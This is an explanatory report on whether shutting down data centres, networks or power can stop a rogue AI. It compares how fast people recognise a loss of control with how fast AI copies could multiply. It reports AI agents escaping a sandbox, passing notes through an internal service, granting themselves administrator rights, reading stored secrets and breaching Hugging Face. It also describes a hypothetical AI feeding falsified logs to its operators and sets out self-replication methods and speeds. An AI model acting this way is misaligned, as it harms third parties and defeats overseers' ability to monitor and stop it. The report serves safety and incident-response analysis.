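# Detection speed versus spread speed in deciding to shut down infrastructure against AI

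## What kind of shutdown is meant, and what has to happen before it works?

An infrastructure shutdown means deliberately switching off data centres, networks or electricity that other people also depend on, to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has escaped human control. The idea comes from industrial safety. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous, and that American policymakers have proposed requiring comparable "kill switches" for AI. An AI is harder to halt than a refinery because it is software and may be able to copy itself to new computers while people are still deciding what to do. Even without copying itself, a powerful system already runs across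 several machines, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it.

### What a rogue AI is and what it runs on

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it and against their intentions. Vermeer (2025) uses a definition with the same two parts in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper. A rogue AI may be anything from a nuisance to a threat to whole governments. The term excludes ordinary software failures and attacks in which a criminal uses an obedient AI. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, leave out both because in each case the authorities can order an owner to act. They focus on what Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency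 Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, call loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI.

The most important part of such a system to contain is the file of model weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

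Suitable hardware mostly means graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications in parallel, with enough memory to hold the model's weights. A laptop cannot run the largest models at a useful speed. But running a model takes far less equipment than training one. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a mid-sized model with about 119 gigabytes of weights on two data-centre GPUs, at a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour. Smaller models in the same experiments needed one GPU, at $1 to $2 an hour. Colgan and colleagues point out that the places where a rogue AI could run are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the places that could have produced it.

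A model's weights can't do anything without a second program, often called a harness, which feeds the model instructions and carries out the commands it writes. Replication means that an AI copies its weights or its harness to another computer and starts to run there. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the AI transferred its weights, harness and prompt (the text that sets its task), and the finished copy needed nothing further from the original machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reserves the term self-replication for a complete working replica. In a lighter form of replication, only the harness moves, and it keeps sending requests to a commercial model in somebody else's data centre. The harness fits on almost any computer, but the company that runs the model can stop it by refusing the requests.

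A developer can stop a model on its own servers by switching them off, but it cannot switch off a stranger's server that holds a complete copy, and that server's owner may not know the copy exists. Someone has to find each machine and persuade or compel its owner to disable the copy, and Air and colleagues stress that every copy must be disabled. It would also be hard to confirm that no copies remained. Training alone spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saved versions, and Barnett calls the verified deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

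Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so authorities would know where to look first. Only a small fraction of internet-exposed servers have suitable GPUs, which Air and colleagues list among the limits on replication outside the laboratory. Both facts help defenders, but less so as models shrink and GPUs spread.

### From monitoring to the power grid

"Pulling the plug" may mean anything from revoking a password to blacking out a region. Colgan and colleagues arrange the measures available in the United States on a six-rung ladder, and for each they name who would have to act and what could go wrong.

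| Rung | Measure | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detecting and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnecting the AI from the network voluntarily, revoking its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Stopping the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
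| 4 | Closing the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Cutting the network by compulsion | Carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Many private parties must act, and one missed connection is a problem |
| 6 | Cutting the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

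Cutting electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive of the six rungs. Colgan and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how events might reach that point. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. The licence gives the original developer no control over the adapted version, so rung 3 is unavailable from the start. Over several weeks, the AI gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It keeps creating new credentials until nobody has a complete list to revoke, which rules out rung 2. Meanwhile, it supplies the firm with falsified logs, and the firm's own monitoring shows nothing.

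The scenario is fiction, but it shows that failures on the lower rungs may not be independent, which the table doesn't show. A capable AI could cause several of them at once by deceiving the people who would give the order or by breaking into the systems that would carry it out. Colgan and colleagues conclude that a hostile system would try to make all the easier measures fail together.

Feldgoise and colleagues sort much the same actions into levels, from chips and buildings up to software and communications. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control over the switch, which need not be the AI's developer. They add that every level includes both narrow and broad actions, which a ladder tends to obscure. A network operator can block a single address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader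 actions may do more collateral damage, so the rung number is only a rough guide to the harm. A developer that withdraws a popular model everywhere (rung 3) could interrupt more people's work than a utility that cuts off one small data centre (rung 6).

On this account, before anyone gives an order, somebody has to work out where the incident originates, the least disruptive action that would still stop it, who owns the relevant switch, and how to reach them. There also has to be a way to check afterwards that the action worked, and all of these steps take time.

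Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts shutdown measures by their collateral damage. Class 0 measures are confined to a single data centre. Class 1 measures substantially restrict infrastructure, for instance by closing whole cloud regions or splitting up networks. Class 2 is the widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which Gruetzemacher expects would disrupt medical, food and water supplies for billions of people. A still more extreme option is to destroy infrastructure. Vermeer examined doing this with nuclear explosions in space, which produce an electromagnetic pulse that can wreck electronics on the ground. He estimated that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse. Other nuclear powers could mistake the attempt for a first strike.

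### Three delays and one window

A shutdown on any of these scales comes after a delay, called the response time, which has three parts. Recognition time runs from the AI's first dangerous act until someone responsible concludes that it is out of control. An alert (a signal from a monitoring system or a person that something may be wrong) can come early in this period without ending it, because someone still has to believe it. Authorisation time runs from that conclusion until someone with the power to order a shutdown does so. Execution time runs from the order until the targeted machines or links are off. A data centre that has lost its grid connection but runs on its own generators is still on.

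The containment window is the time during which a shutdown can still reach enough copies to stop the spread. For a shutdown to succeed, the response time must be shorter than the containment window. Both are measured from the AI's first dangerous act, because the first warning may come much later. In the Brown scenario, the AI works behind false logs for weeks. If it had spent those weeks copying itself, an operator who pulled the cables ten minutes after the first warning would still have been weeks late.

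Colgan and colleagues write in a footnote that "pulling the plug is unlikely to work" if a system facing shutdown can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, and they confine their analysis to systems that cannot. Their wording is, if anything, a little generous to the defenders, since it leaves out the time needed to carry out the order. However, the same footnote describes some AI agents as apparently able to move rapidly to almost any device. That fits the light kind of replication, where only the driving program moves. An AI that carries its own weights still has to find a machine with the right chips and over a hundred gigabytes of free space, at least if its model is like the largest that Air and colleagues copied.

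The condition gets harder to meet towards the top of the ladder. When a developer stops its own model, one organisation recognises the problem, authorises the shutdown and carries it out. Forcing a network shutdown requires many private companies to act, and probably involves a legal dispute over whether anyone may compel them. The measures that reach the most copies are therefore also likely to be the slowest, and every failed attempt lower down uses up some of the time available. This is a reason to skip rungs when the signs are bad, but it has to be weighed against the collateral damage and the chance that the alert was mistaken. Somani and colleagues found that no clear thresholds exist for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so for now the people in charge would have to decide that during the emergency.

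### Where the copies are

How much has to be switched off depends on how far the AI has spread. If it is confined to known machines, nobody needs to black out a region. Vermeer told the journalist Peter Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, and that local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen up to September 2026. Cutting power to the site is worth considering only if the people who control the machines cannot or will not act. Colgan and colleagues describe this situation when they say a power shutdown is most wanted in a "middle-range scenario", where a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware and no developer can stop it. They argue that in a true civilisational emergency, governments might ignore the legal obstacles anyway.

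In the second case, the AI has spread to a limited number of sites. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats this as the optimistic version of an escape, because authorities can still locate the data centres and shut them down. This is the first case in which broad measures become an option, and the one in which they have the best chance of success: closing several facilities at once, cutting the links between them, or cutting power to a district when that is quicker than finding the right building. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify.

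A system might not stay in this condition for long. Gruetzemacher thinks it unlikely that an incident would ever call for closing just two or three data centres, and expects a sudden jump from one facility to something much larger. If that is right, the second case would soon become the third, and a plan that relies on the second would have to work very fast.

The third case is worldwide spread, with copies on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether shutting down such a system is technically feasible. Grid cuts and a global internet shutdown appear in the literature as last resorts, but with a more limited aim. Disrupting the internet could keep the copies from multiplying and coordinating. Vermeer concludes that it would not remove them, and people would then have to hunt them down without the internet. Gruetzemacher would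 hold back a Class 2 shutdown until the danger exceeds the near-certain catastrophe that the shutdown itself would cause.

Surviving copies are those that can still run after a shutdown, and they matter even while inactive. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program to monitor the news. When reports show that the authorities are restoring the networks, the program reassembles the model and restarts it. The model might run very slowly that way, but the authorities would have to deal with it again, and it would have information about their first response.

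## How fast could an AI copy itself across computers?

The length of the containment window depends on how quickly the copies multiply. The usual measure is the doubling time, which is how long the number of running copies takes to double. Ten doublings turn one copy into 1,024, and twenty turn it into about a million. Nobody has measured a doubling time for a rogue AI outside the laboratory, so estimates have to rely on past computer worms and on experiments in which researchers told a model to copy itself.

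### Computer worms as an upper bound

Computer worms are malicious programs that spread between machines on their own. *Code-Red*, a study by Moore, Shannon and claffy, found that the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. CAIDA, an internet measurement centre in San Diego, reported that the worm took over more than 2,000 new machines a minute at its peak. If it started from a single machine, the number of infected machines doubled 18 or 19 times, or once every 45 minutes on average. The early doublings must have been quicker, since worms of this type slow down as they run out of new machines.

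Slammer, also known as Sapphire, spread far faster. It appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, and the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines in total. Starting from one machine, sixteen doublings nearly reach that total and would take a little over two minutes at the initial rate, so the slow final stage took up most of the ten minutes.

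Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived a mathematical model of worm growth from the Code Red data. The standard equation for this kind of spread is

growth in copies per hour = r × N × (1 − N/V)

where N is the number of infected machines, V is the number that the worm could ever infect, and r is the number of new copies that one copy makes per hour while nearly all targets are still free. Early in an outbreak the bracket is close to 1, growth is exponential, and the doubling time is about 0.69 divided by r. Later, most of the machines that the worm tries already have it, and the curve flattens out at V. So a worm has a speed and a ceiling, and the two can vary independently.

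Slammer spread fast because it was small. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* explains that the whole worm fitted into a single packet, the small unit in which computers send data over a network. ScienceBlog quotes Staniford, who co-wrote that paper, as saying that an infected machine on a connection of one megabit per second could send out 300 copies every second. That is roughly 400 bytes per copy, less than the text of this paragraph. Slammer sent its packets without waiting for replies, every target had the same flaw in the same Microsoft database software, and a copy could start work as soon as it arrived. Its own traffic eventually clogged the network and slowed the worm down. *Inside the Slammer Worm* concluded that it had spread too quickly for people to respond effectively.

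### What slows an AI down

The 119-gigabyte model that Air and colleagues copied is about 300 million times the size of Slammer. The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the space each one takes up. Developers often store a parameter in two bytes, but they can round it to four bits, a quarter of that, with some loss of quality. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter model, rounded in this way, from a 768-megabyte file on a cheap single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory.

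The shortest possible transfer time is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. The table uses 20 megabits per second for a home upload and one gigabit per second for a link between servers. Real connections can be much faster or slower.

| Model | File size | At 20 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 1 billion parameters, rounded to four bits | 0.77 gigabytes | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
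| Mid-sized, as copied by Air and colleagues | 119 gigabytes | 13 hours | 16 minutes |
| Largest openly published models | 1 terabyte | 4.6 days | 2.2 hours |

Every machine that has received the whole file can pass it on, so total sending capacity grows with the number of copies. The number of copies therefore can't double in less time than it takes to transfer the file once. For a large model, a transfer takes days over home connections and minutes or hours between servers, where other steps may well take longer than the transfer.

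An AI can get around the upload limit if its weights have been published. In some runs by Air and colleagues, the AI downloaded its weights to the new machine from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, without anyone suggesting it. A secret model that had escaped from its developer would have to send each copy from a machine that already held one, at least until somebody put the weights on a public site.

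A copy also needs a processor that can run it, whereas Slammer could run on any computer that had the flaw. Scarce GPUs mostly lower V, the ceiling in the equation, but they also lower r if the AI has to search a long time for a suitable machine.

The AI would also have to get hold of each machine, by breaking in or by paying. A single GPU rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so a thousand copies of a smaller model, each on its own GPU, would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. The AI would have to earn or steal that money without a bank or cloud provider stopping it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described this kind of danger in 2024 in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. Air and colleagues credit it with defining autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

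An AI that breaks into computers pays no rent for them, but it takes longer to break into each one than Slammer did, because it has to examine the machine, work out an attack and try again when it fails. Defenders could stop Code Red or Slammer by patching a single piece of software, whereas an AI that devises a separate attack for each target doesn't depend on any one flaw and can carry on after a patch. It would therefore tend to have a lower r than a conventional worm and possibly a higher V among machines that can run it.

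### What the experiments measured

In the least demanding experiments, researchers gave the AI access to the place where the copy would go. Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 AI systems at Fudan University and found that 11 could replicate themselves (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). Some used models with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. The group's earlier paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), tested two models and found that an AI could need more than 30 steps of planning and action to copy itself.

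These results show that fairly small models can do the installation work. They are weak evidence of how fast an AI could spread, because the AI didn't have to find a machine or break into it. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested more of the process with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that covers obtaining resources, stealing weights, installing them on new computers and staying there. They concluded that the five leading models they tested weren't yet a credible threat, although the models could do many of the separate parts and were improving quickly.

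In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested these steps together. They told an AI agent to break into a named web server, extract the login details and install a working copy of a model there. Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. They ran more than 1,000 experiments across the whole project.

Qwen3.5-122B, which has 119 gigabytes of weights, produced a working copy of itself in 9 of 47 attempts, or 19 percent. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48, or 33 percent, on a single GPU. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate to 7 percent. Two commercial models attempted the same task with Qwen's weights because they have no access to their own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and OpenAI's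 GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Their results measure skill at hacking and installation, and suggest what open models may be able to do a little later.

Making one copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and no human stepped in after the first instruction.

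This was a chain, in which each new copy made one more, so it ended with four machines. If the older copies had also gone on copying, there would have been eight after three rounds, and the doubling time would have been 54 minutes. That holds only if every attempt succeeds. Suppose instead that each attempt takes a time t and succeeds with probability p, and that every copy keeps trying. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 1 + p per round, and

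doubling time = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + p)

If each attempt takes 54 minutes and 33 percent succeed, the number of copies doubles every 2.2 hours. At the 6 percent success rate that Qwen3.5-122B reached on the third hop in another series of tests, doubling takes almost 11 hours. These estimates assume that failures take as long as successes and that another suitable target is always available. Air and colleagues gave their agent the target's name. They think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

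In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that had to look for its targets within a single network. At the University of Toronto, they built a simulated company with 33 machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, and released a worm driven by an open model that fits on one GPU. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. On average, the worm had copied itself to 20.4 machines by the end of a run, and the longest chain of copies in a run was about five generations.

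Growth from one machine to about 21 in a week is 4.4 doublings, or an average of one every 38 hours. However, the number of copies rose in a straight line at first, by about three machines a day, and then levelled off when only the difficult targets remained. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show exponential growth even if the worm is capable of it. The 38-hour figure therefore roughly describes one week in one small network, and it would be risky to apply it to the internet.

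The worm identified the right weakness in 82 percent of attempts but gained full control in only 44 percent, usually because the attack code it wrote contained errors. Once it had control, it used purpose-built tools to install itself and succeeded 88 percent of the time. It also exploited flaws that became public after the model's training ended, by reading the published descriptions.

Most of the copies in the count of 20.4 were of the light kind, because only five of the 33 machines were designated as having GPUs. On the others, the worm installed its harness and sent its questions to a model running elsewhere. To save hardware, Guan and colleagues also supplied the model from a shared pool of GPUs during the main runs, and they warn that this may make the measured times optimistic. When they tested the full installation separately on a GPU machine, it worked in 68.8 percent of 32 attempts.

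All of this still relied on data-centre GPUs. In October 2026, Anthropic's security researchers looked at whether a worm could run without them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. The researchers also split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. It ran at 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word).

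Another test used a closed network of eight simulated Android devices, each with an open port that required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, reached all eight in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it.

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days. A model running on the TV boxes at 0.39 tokens per second writes only about 1,400 tokens an hour, which suggests why. If making one copy required 100,000 tokens (an assumed figure), writing them would take about three days, so bandwidth would hardly matter. Each new copy would also need 15 more boxes, since one copy occupied 15.

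### Would it work outside the laboratory?

One critic of the Anthropic study, Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that it showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the researchers had engineered it to succeed, according to The Dispute Index. He has a point about hacking, since an open port without a login leaves little to hack. Zhou and Freeman themselves call the result an upper bound on what would happen with real devices. But the Palisade and Toronto experiments did include break-ins, and in the Palisade chain the model that did the hacking was also the one copied. No experiment has yet combined all the steps on ordinary, defended machines.

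These experiments differ from real networks most in their defences. Neither Air and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues used intrusion detection or security software on the targets, and every machine in the Toronto network had at least one planted flaw. On a real network, vulnerable machines sit among well-protected ones, and each failed attack gives someone a chance to notice. This should lengthen the doubling time, but there is no good basis for estimating by how much. AI has hacked real organisations, at least when people directed it. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a manipulated version of its Claude Code tool carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work.

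Sceptics can also point out that a 119-gigabyte file leaving a small office would look odd, as would a GPU there that suddenly runs at full load. Air and colleagues note that both are routine in a company that works with AI. The places with the best hardware for a rogue AI may therefore be where it attracts the least attention. Air and colleagues' agents also used several transfer methods, which makes it harder to write a rule that catches them all.

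Small models need little hardware, which is the usual answer to the scarcity of GPUs, but they are much less capable. A 0.77-gigabyte model file is no larger than many films and can run on a computer that costs less than a tank of petrol. But when Saxton gave the one-billion-parameter model three rules and a list of three household devices to control, it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

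It is uncertain how long that will remain true. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, with small replicators possible soon after. The success rate in the Palisade tests rose quickly, from 6 percent for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). By December 2026 there were models stronger than any in the Palisade or Toronto experiments.

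Zhou and Freeman wrote in October 2026 that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". According to Air and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though the measured ability to self-replicate had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years. The absence of cases in the wild is some evidence that replication is still hard or that models seldom try it. It is weaker evidence about speed, because we can't observe how fast a worm spreads if nobody has released it.

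Bonifacic (2026) says in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the threat is less novel than it seems. That's fair for household devices, which criminals assembled into botnets long before AI could help. But it is not altogether reassuring, because it means that many badly protected machines already exist.

### A range of doubling times

The evidence supports several doubling times, depending on what spreads and where. The figures for GPU servers come from the calculation above.

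| Doubling time | What spreads | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to about 45 minutes | A tiny program, as with Slammer and Code Red | One flaw shared by a great many machines, and no weights to move |
| About 1 hour | Weights and harness, between GPU servers | Every attempt succeeds, and the next undefended target is always known |
| 2 to 11 hours | Weights and harness, between GPU servers | 33 to 6 percent of attempts succeed, with known and undefended targets |
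| 1 to 2 days | Mostly the harness, with a few GPU machines doing the reasoning | The AI searches one network in which every machine is vulnerable |
| Several days | A small model on household devices | Small models become more reliable, and their hardware stays slow |
| No lasting growth | Any of these | Defenders remove copies as fast as they appear, or targets run out |

If copies would double every two days when left alone, and defenders find and remove half of them every two days, the number stays level (see the last row). The experiments measured only how fast copies appeared, because nobody was removing any.

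For an AI that carries its own weights, an hour is close to the fastest copying time that the experiments support, and it requires conditions that are rare in real networks. A day or more seems a better guess for a model like those tested in 2026 if it had to find its own targets among defended machines. A stronger model could be much faster, because better hacking would reduce the searching and failed attempts that probably make up most of the difference between an hour and a day. Better hacking wouldn't shorten the transfer itself, which takes 16 minutes for 119 gigabytes over a gigabit link, but a faster link or a smaller file would.

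An AI could also spread in two stages, first sending out a small conventional worm to take over machines quickly, then installing its weights on the few that could run them. The first stage could in principle approach the speed of Code Red, or even Slammer if a suitable flaw existed. Most of the infected machines would hold no weights and would depend on a model elsewhere for any reasoning, so the AI could survive on its own in far fewer places than the number of infections would suggest.

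## How long does it take people to recognise that an AI is out of control?

The most detailed record of how long people take comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site from which the Palisade agents had downloaded weights. By then, agents at OpenAI had been getting around the company's restrictions for weeks, and staff had investigated several of the resulting alerts. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 gives the times of the main events to the minute.

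### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox that should have kept them off the internet, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. During training runs in May, agents had discovered that they could use Artifactory to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

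| Time (UTC), 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents first reach outside machines through Artifactory, and an internal team notices forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, responders trace it to the agents, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July, 19:50 | After an outage, responders open a security incident and later take Artifactory offline |
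| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt Artifactory comes online |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's production systems leak data to the agents for the first time |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who did it |
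| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives a new alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin to stop the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own incident with the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI has shut down the known workloads of the research model's family and locked down the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
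| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

The alert of 27 June was about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open connections. The responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't have to stop.

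A week later, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it crashed. While restoring it, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Three attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. But the repair held for less than two days, because agents had found another way out by just after midnight on 8 July.

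From there the agents took a little over three days to get their first data out of Hugging Face's production systems, the machines that run its public service. One of them ran a command there 11 hours and 29 minutes later. Less than 13 hours after that, and about a day after the first leak, they had administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of machines that an operator manages together.

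Hugging Face recognised that something was wrong much sooner than OpenAI did. It ended the attack on 13 July, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Some of that time was lost because an automated system connected the warning signs but assigned them the wrong severity and didn't page the on-call staff, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own timeline. The break-in had begun on a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious signal will now page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

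OpenAI's three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also fell on weekends. The last came at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where the company is based. Nothing published shows whether the timing affected its response.

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data (Fortune, 2026). Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had used them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies finding these credentials as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

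### Measuring the delay

Recognition time starts with the AI's first dangerous act, and several acts in this case could count as the first. The table shows the time from each of them to the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents.

| Counting from | Time until the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|
| First internet access through Artifactory, 26 May | 53 days 18 hours |
| Administrator rights over Artifactory, 26 June | 22 days 16 hours |
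| Internet access after the rebuild, 8 July | 11 days 12 hours |
| First leak of Hugging Face's data, 11 July | 8 days 7 hours |

The fairest single figure for this attack is probably eleven and a half days, counted from 8 July, when the agents that broke into Hugging Face got out. A stricter count could start on 26 June, because agents that make themselves administrators of their developer's systems are arguably already out of control, even if they haven't reached anyone else's.

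Once staff took an alert seriously, they acted within hours. They stopped the first runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert of 19 July, which includes the time they took to recognise the problem and decide to act. During those hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, took over an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI found the last version on 29 July, ten days after the alert, although all of these models were running on its own premises.

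An AI that doubled its number of copies every 38 hours, the average pace of the Toronto worm, would go from one copy to about 150 in eleven and a half days if it kept finding machines.

### Why an alert is not recognition

By the end of June, people at OpenAI already had most of the relevant facts. A team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out, and the responders of 27 June knew about the message board. Yet when Artifactory went down in July, OpenAI says the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Either the information had not reached the people who needed to act on it, or it had reached them without its significance being clear.

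An alert concerns a single event, whereas recognition is a judgement that the AI is acting against its developer's intentions and will probably continue to. The two can be weeks apart even when the facts are correct. In a hacking test, a port sweep may look like a sign that the test is working. This could explain the advice of 27 June, but that is a guess because OpenAI hasn't published the reasons for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the technical report for leaving out OpenAI employees' reasoning.

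For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents did. Their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation, so the only account of the decision of 27 June comes from the company that made it.

On 5 July, staff treated the problem as a break-in through faulty software. They repaired the fault and let the hacking evaluations restart two days later. That is the normal response to a software flaw, but it does little about agents that will look for another one. Even after the breach, OpenAI was slow to decide what kind of event it was dealing with. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue",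 and only later as the work of models that had turned to misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not intend) to solve hard tasks.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Better sensors can reduce the number of missed signs, but they wouldn't have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the sensor worked and the responders understood what it had detected.

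OpenAI has nevertheless put much of its effort into better detection. Its expanded monitoring system reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. The company estimates that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the first leak, the page would have come by early on 10 July. That is nine days before the alert that led to action, but possibly two days after the agents reached the internet.

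OpenAI made this judgement after studying the incident in detail, when it knew what sort of behaviour to look for, and it gives no figure for how often the same system would page people for false alarms. A page also doesn't stop the activity by itself, which is presumably why OpenAI now expects staff to pause it if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### What the agents were not trying to do

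OpenAI's report describes no copying of model weights to outside machines, although it doesn't expressly rule it out. The agents ran commands on other people's computers, but as far as the published record shows, the models stayed on OpenAI's, so OpenAI could end the incident by stopping its own runs. The incident is therefore evidence about how quickly people recognise a problem, but it provides almost no evidence about how an AI would replicate or whether anyone could catch the copies.

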